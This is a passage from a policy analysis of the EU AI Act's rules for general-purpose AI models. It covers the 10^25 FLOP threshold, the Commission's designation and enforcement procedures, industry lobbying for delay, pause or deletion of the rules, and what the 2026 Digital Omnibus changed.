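The indirect evidence weakly suggests that the effect is not large. If designation were seriously deterring companies, their associations would probably have mentioned it when they proposed changes to the Act. *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (PPC Land, 2026) also reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all committed to the Code of Practice, while Meta declined. So several of the largest developers were willing to plan for the systemic-risk duties. But their best models exceed the threshold anyway, so their behaviour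 is little evidence of how a smaller company just below it would act. The claim about investment may be true for some such companies, but for now it is a plausible guess.

### Predictability against flexibility

Carey doubts that better thresholds could solve the problem. Carey argues that legislators did not know what harm general-purpose AI models would do, so they used "systemic risk" as a stand-in for their uncertainty. They tied the category to the capabilities of existing models and left later corrections to the Commission. Carey says this "institutionalised" the uncertainty, making it a stable part of the law. The same criticism applies to the compute threshold, which is based on past models and does not indicate which harms the law is trying to prevent.

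Carey gives an example from fisheries of a clear rule that may have been wrong. The EU regulated the mesh size of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, on the theory that this would protect stocks. Scientists later questioned whether it was wise to remove the large fish, which were more likely to produce large offspring.

Carey also thinks that, because the Act leaves the meaning of systemic risk so open, model developers help to define it through the Code of Practice and may favour risks they can measure. Carey adds that, because the duties attach to models, the AI systems built with them may escape similar scrutiny, even though much of the harm would occur there. Carey still considers regulation essential and objects mainly to systemic risk as the category for it.

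The argument conflates two separate questions, whether the law covers a provider's model and what danger the law is meant to address. The compute threshold settles only the first, but does so fairly well. A speed limit of 50 km/h is similarly arbitrary, since driving at 49 is hardly safer than driving at 51, but drivers still know how to obey it. BSA and BDI's complaint that thresholds are arbitrary is therefore separate from the question of legal certainty, and the obvious remedy, looking more closely at each model's actual risk, would make the rules harder to predict.

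Carey is more persuasive on the general dilemma, which the article takes from Julia Black, a scholar of regulation. Detailed rules offer certainty but leave the regulator unable to respond to surprises, while looser rules let it respond but leave companies uncertain. The AI Act tries to provide both certainty and room to respond by combining a fixed threshold with a flexible power, so changing either one affects how much the Act relies on the other.

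The proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would affect, for example, a model trained with 3×10^25 FLOP. The Act now presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities, and the provider can calculate before training begins that the presumption will apply.

If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Such a model could still be classified as posing systemic risk if its assessed capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designated it. The Commission currently reads the Act as not requiring providers below the threshold to notify. If it kept to that reading, only designation would matter in practice, and providers would have to predict how the Commission would weigh the Annex XIII criteria. General-purpose models start at roughly 10^23 FLOP, so the range in which the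 Commission relies on designation would grow from a factor of 100 to a factor of 1,000. The added models would be the largest in that range and among the most likely to be designated.

The provider might still welcome the change. Suppose the extra duties cost €10 million, rebuttal is hopeless, and the chance of designation under the new rule is 20%. The provider's expected cost falls from €10 million to €2 million, and it no longer knows whether it will be designated. A business could reasonably accept that trade, but the argument for it concerns the burden of the rules rather than legal certainty.

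The Commission could make designation more predictable without moving the threshold. It could amend Annex XIII by delegated act to add cut-offs, or publish guidance on which combinations of benchmark scores and user numbers would normally lead to designation. Fixed scores would soon be outdated, as Microsoft's remarks on benchmarks suggest, and developers might tune their models to stay just under them. Non-binding guidance with examples seems more promising, because most providers could predict whether their models would be designated and the Commission would remain free to deal with an unusual model.

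### Certainty through procedure

CCIA Europe took another approach in its April 2026 response to the Commission's draft rules on model evaluations and fines. It mostly accepted that the Commission would have large powers and asked for tighter procedures around them. For instance, the draft gave a provider at least 14 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, but CCIA Europe wanted at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, which it described as in line with EU competition law.

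The final rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), are dated 20 July and entered into force on 10 August. They partly met some of the requests.

| Subject | March 2026 draft | CCIA Europe's request | Adopted regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, up to two months | At least 21 days |
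| Length of the answer | 50 pages | Waivers for good reasons | 50 pages, no waiver |
| Reopening closed cases | "At any time" | Only for significant new evidence | By decision, on an open list of grounds |
| Period for imposing fines | Five years, restarting when interrupted, up to ten | Pause instead of restart; closed list of interruptions; absolute maximum | Essentially unchanged |
| Emergency measures before a case opens | Allowed | Delete, or add a hearing and a stricter test | Allowed |
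| Outside experts | No formal way to object | A right to object | Provider may submit reasoned observations |

The Commission dropped the words "at any time", which CCIA Europe had attacked, from the provision on reopening closed cases. The grounds named in the adopted text are decisions based on incomplete or misleading information, broken commitments, ineffective measures and significant changes in a model's systemic risks. The word "including" precedes this list, so the Commission may be able to rely on other grounds. A provider with a closed case is somewhat safer than under the draft, but there is still no time limit on reopening.

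The Commission also softened its rules on access to models. Under the final text, it can still demand all the access that a provider's employees have, but that access must be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. This change is hard to credit to CCIA Europe alone, because AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, had asked for access "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives", as PPC Land reported.

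The Commission normally has five years to fine a provider after an infringement ends. If an infringement ended on 1 September 2026, the Commission would have until September 2031. A request for documents in June 2031 would restart the five years, giving the Commission until June 2036. Further steps could extend the deadline only to September 2036, plus any time the EU courts spent reviewing the Commission's decision. CCIA Europe wanted a limit that nothing could extend. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

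In October the Commission proposed a similar limitation period, again capped at ten years, for certain AI systems under its direct supervision (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, broadly supports those limitation rules as a contribution to legal certainty in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The institute and CCIA Europe both have a point, because a ten-year cap is more certain than no cap, but five years without restarts would be more certain still.

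These procedural gains do not apply to designation. A company whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can now better predict how the Commission would investigate it for an infringement, but it is no better able to predict whether the Commission will designate the model.

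## The 2025 calls to delay or simplify the rules, and what came of them

In 2025 associations and companies asked for four kinds of relief from the rules on general-purpose AI models: a later start, a grace period for the Code of Practice, an exemption for models already on the market, and deletion of the rules. The EU granted none of these, but it did postpone a different part of the Act, the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as recruitment (Annex III) or built into regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). Several papers asked for relief from both sets of rules, so this postponement is easily mistaken for a concession on general-purpose models.

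Three of the four demands would probably have suspended, narrowed or abolished the Commission's power to designate models, although none was aimed at it, because that power is in the same chapter of the Act as the providers' duties.

### The missing documents

The rules for general-purpose models were due to apply from 2 August 2025, and the AI Office was supposed to publish the Code of Practice in early May. That month ten associations, including BSA, CCIA Europe and the Danish and Swedish business federations, issued a joint statement, *Putting Simplification into Action*. They mainly wanted a simpler Code, and objected to mandatory outside involvement in risk assessments, complex reporting and copyright measures that they thought went beyond the Act. They warned that a Code with these requirements would create legal uncertainty and discourage companies from signing. On timing, they asked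 only for "sufficient time to comply" and gave no date.

In June CCIA Europe went further and called for a postponement. Less than two months before the rules were due to apply, the Code, the Commission guidelines and the template for summaries of training data were all unfinished. CCIA Europe argued that rushing would undermine the Act's goal of legal certainty. It wanted the Commission to finish the documents first and then give companies a reasonable but unspecified period to comply. It also wanted authorities to let companies correct good-faith mistakes before imposing penalties.

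This request for delay had the most concrete reason of any. A company that fine-tuned someone else's model could not be sure whether it would count as a provider in August until the final guidelines appeared in July. The reason was weaker for the largest developers, who had known the 10^25 FLOP threshold and the text of their duties since 2024. It no longer applied once the Commission published all three documents in July, though CCIA Europe could still complain of short notice.

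The Act also barred the Commission from fining providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and it gave providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that launched a new model in autumn 2025 had legal duties from the first day, but it had most of a year to correct mistakes before it could be fined.

### The two-year pause

On 3 July 2025 nearly 50 heads of large European companies published an open letter to the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. They asked it to propose a two-year "clock-stop" on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) names Airbus, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and Philips among the companies whose leaders signed. These four companies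 mostly use AI and are not known for training the largest models.

The signatories asked for a pause because the Code was still missing and to allow time "for further simplification of the new rules". Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that they accepted the need for regulation and that "their concern is legal certainty". That explanation seems right for the missing Code but doubtful for simplification. If the EU had paused the rules to rewrite them, companies would have known less about their August 2027 duties than they already knew about their August 2025 duties.

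Rauer's colleague Anna-Lena Kempf pointed out that all new laws begin with some uncertainty, since no court decisions or administrative orders yet show how to apply them. This is arguably a reason against a pause, because courts and regulators can hardly issue them for rules that do not yet apply.

BDI made a similar request on 15 July, after the Commission had published the Code. It wanted the rules for general-purpose models and the related codes to apply 24 months later, in August 2027. BDI argued at length for postponing the high-risk duties, citing late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. Its request on general-purpose models takes up one sentence, gives no separate reason, and does not appear in its executive summary. BDI also said that many companies regard regulatory uncertainty as an obstacle to investment, but it was referring to AI rules in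 general.

BusinessEurope's request was narrower and harder to interpret. Its *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025), published in July, calls in one bullet point for a "grace period" for implementing the Code, but does not say how long it should last or why companies needed it. The AI Act example in the same entry concerns high-risk systems, for which guidelines were due only six months before the duties took effect. Because the Code is voluntary, it has no legal deadline to extend, so BusinessEurope presumably meant that the Commission should not hold signatories to every commitment at once.

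### The Commission's refusal

The Commission turned down the company heads' request. Agence Europe reported that it was not open to a general grace period "at this stage". According to Pinsent Masons, Politico had reported around the same time that the Commission was considering delaying implementation of the Code until the end of 2025. The Commission was also due to decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, depending partly on whether the technical standards were ready.

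A formal postponement before 2 August was hardly possible. The dates are in the Act, so the Commission could only propose new ones for Parliament and the Council to adopt. The EU's ordinary legislative procedure took about 20 months on average between 2019 and 2024, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026). The company heads published their letter 30 days before the rules were due to apply, so even a much faster procedure would probably have produced a pause only after companies had started to comply.

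### Exempting existing models

In June 2025, DIGITALEUROPE proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems until 12 months after the relevant technical standard was published. It did not ask for a general delay to the rules on general-purpose models, but it wanted an exemption for older models that nobody had heavily modified. Their providers would still need a copyright policy and a summary of training data from August 2027.

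DIGITALEUROPE argued that without an exemption, companies might withdraw older models because compliance would cost more than the models were worth, which would hurt businesses that had built products on them. This is plausible for a model with few remaining users. But the association gave no example or figures, and the Act already gave companies two years, until August 2027, to bring older models into compliance. Developers replace their models so often that many would be obsolete by then.

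The exemption would also have let a developer keep a very capable model from July 2025 on the market indefinitely without the extra duties for systemic-risk models, while a weaker competing model launched in September had to meet them. On its face, the proposal exempted older models from the whole chapter on general-purpose models, including designation, so the Commission could not have designated one even if new evidence showed that it was dangerous.

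### Meta's refusal and its call for deletion

Unlike Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its global affairs chief, announced the decision on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025. RTTNews' *Meta Rejects EU AI Code, Calling It Regulatory Overreach* (2025) quotes his complaint that the Code "introduces legal uncertainties for developers". He also argued that it went beyond the Act, but neither complaint was about how the EU classifies models.

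Meta still has to meet its duties under the Act, but refusing to sign the Code may have left it less certain how to do so, because it cannot rely on the Code to show compliance.

In a submission of 14 October on the Commission's planned simplification package, Meta (2025) called for a pause in implementing and enforcing the whole Act, followed by the removal of Chapter V, which contains all the main rules on general-purpose models. It argued that the EU should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and product safety could then deal with much of the harm.

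Part of Meta's case for deletion was that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was "technically unmeasurable" and that efficient models such as DeepSeek's R1 had come close to the leading models with much less compute. Microsoft wanted a higher threshold, but Meta thought no delegated act could fix the system. Meta's chapter on general-purpose models does not discuss designation, which is the Act's main way to cover such efficient models.

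As evidence that the Act deters investment, Meta also reported that over 70 listed companies had named the Act as a business risk in filings with the US securities regulator, and that only 20% of founders expected it to have a positive impact. Neither figure is strong evidence about general-purpose models. Companies have legal reasons to list almost every possible risk in such filings, and a founder who does not expect a benefit may not expect harm either.

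The more serious weakness is that a rule about uses cannot easily replace some duties on developers. A hospital that reaches a model through a web interface can check how well the model answers medical questions, but cannot protect its weights from theft or test a version without safeguards. If dangerous capabilities are the concern, the developer has to do at least part of the work.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

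The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. BusinessEurope's director general, Markus Beyrer, welcomed it the same day. In BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), he praised the flexibility in implementing the AI Act and said legislators should strengthen it. He did not mention general-purpose models.

DIGITALEUROPE was more critical. In February 2026 it urged Parliament and the Council to request a separate, fast-tracked law postponing the high-risk duties, arguing that combining the delay with other amendments would force them to choose "urgency over quality". It also objected that the duties could start early if the Commission decided that companies had enough support available, and it wanted December 2027 and August 2028 as the default dates.

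The association wanted a fixed date for the start of companies' duties, rather than one that depended on the Commission's judgement. It could have made a similar argument about designation, but in its papers it does not apply this reasoning to models below 10^25 FLOP.

Parliament approved the law on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. They kept the delay in the same law as the other changes, but set fixed dates. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the duties for Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. BDI and BusinessEurope had wanted a delay of at least 24 months for both.

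The legislators did not change the core rules on general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 55 and Annex XIII), which include those on the threshold and designation. They also kept the start date of 2 August 2025 and the August 2027 deadline for older models. The exemption for existing products still covers only high-risk systems.

The European Parliament and Council said they delayed the high-risk rules because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. This suggests why they did not extend the delay to general-purpose models, which by then had a Code, guidelines and a single enforcer, the Commission. DIGITALEUROPE itself noted that the duties for these models already applied, "supported by a code of practice in the absence of harmonised standards". The legislators also cited legal certainty against further delay when they asked the Commission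 to have its supporting measures for high-risk systems ready on time.

A few changes do affect general-purpose models at the edges:

- The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice for these models through an implementing act. It assesses whether the code is adequate and publishes the result, and providers may rely on a code that passes.
- The AI Office gains exclusive supervision of many AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. DIGITALEUROPE had asked for wider central powers, but also for an independent office, which it did not get.
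- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and that were on the market before 2 August 2026, had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output as artificial. The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period, DIGITALEUROPE wanted 12 months, and the legislators allowed four.

The legislators also restated the Commission's powers to amend the compute threshold and Annex XIII by delegated act. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to such an act, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission could therefore still change the threshold or the annex without another omnibus.

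### A later attempt at a pause

*Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, an unsigned two-page paper filed in the German lobby register while the legislators were negotiating, called for a pause of the whole Act, including the rules for general-purpose models, until at least August 2028. The pause would allow a review focused on competitiveness and, the paper argued, provide legal certainty.

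Meta probably filed the paper. Its number, SG2603310073, is very close to those of two papers that Lobbyregister (2026) lists under registration R002228, and Lobbyregister's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026) shows that this registration belongs to Meta's German company. The paper also resembles Meta's October submission in using the unusual abbreviation "GPAIM" and calling for regulators to have an explicit duty to consider innovation.

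Two other entries definitely come from Facebook Germany. In Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2026), the company calls for a pause in implementing the Act. In Lobbyregister's *Änderungen am EU Regulierungsrahmen für KI* (2026), it calls for the Commission to revise and harmonise the Code, the guidelines and the transparency templates. It first registered the second request on 30 September 2025, two weeks before Meta proposed deleting the rules those documents explain. Meta seems to have pursued modest and radical changes at the same time.

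In 2026, legal certainty was a weaker argument for a pause than it had been in June 2025. The rules for general-purpose models had applied for more than seven months, and several large developers had committed to the Code. A pause would have suspended duties that companies were already meeting, with no indication of what would replace them.

| Demand | Made by | Outcome | Effect on designation if granted |
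|---|---|---|---|
| Later start for general-purpose rules | CCIA Europe, company heads, BDI | Not granted | Probably no designations before the new date |
| Pause until at least August 2028 | Probably Meta | Not granted | Power probably suspended |
| Grace period for the Code | BusinessEurope | No change to the Act, which already ruled out fines before August 2026 | None |
| Exemption for existing models | DIGITALEUROPE | Not granted; original deadline of August 2027 kept | Older models out of reach until modified |
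| Deletion of Chapter V | Meta | Not granted | Power abolished along with the threshold |

### The start of enforcement

Although some companies had hoped for a pause, the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026, as the Act had always provided. The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, and a provider that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.

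The Commission can send these requests to providers of any general-purpose model, including one trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A request does not mean the Commission has designated the model or plans to. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 still have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so for now the Commission can enforce the full set of duties only for newer models.
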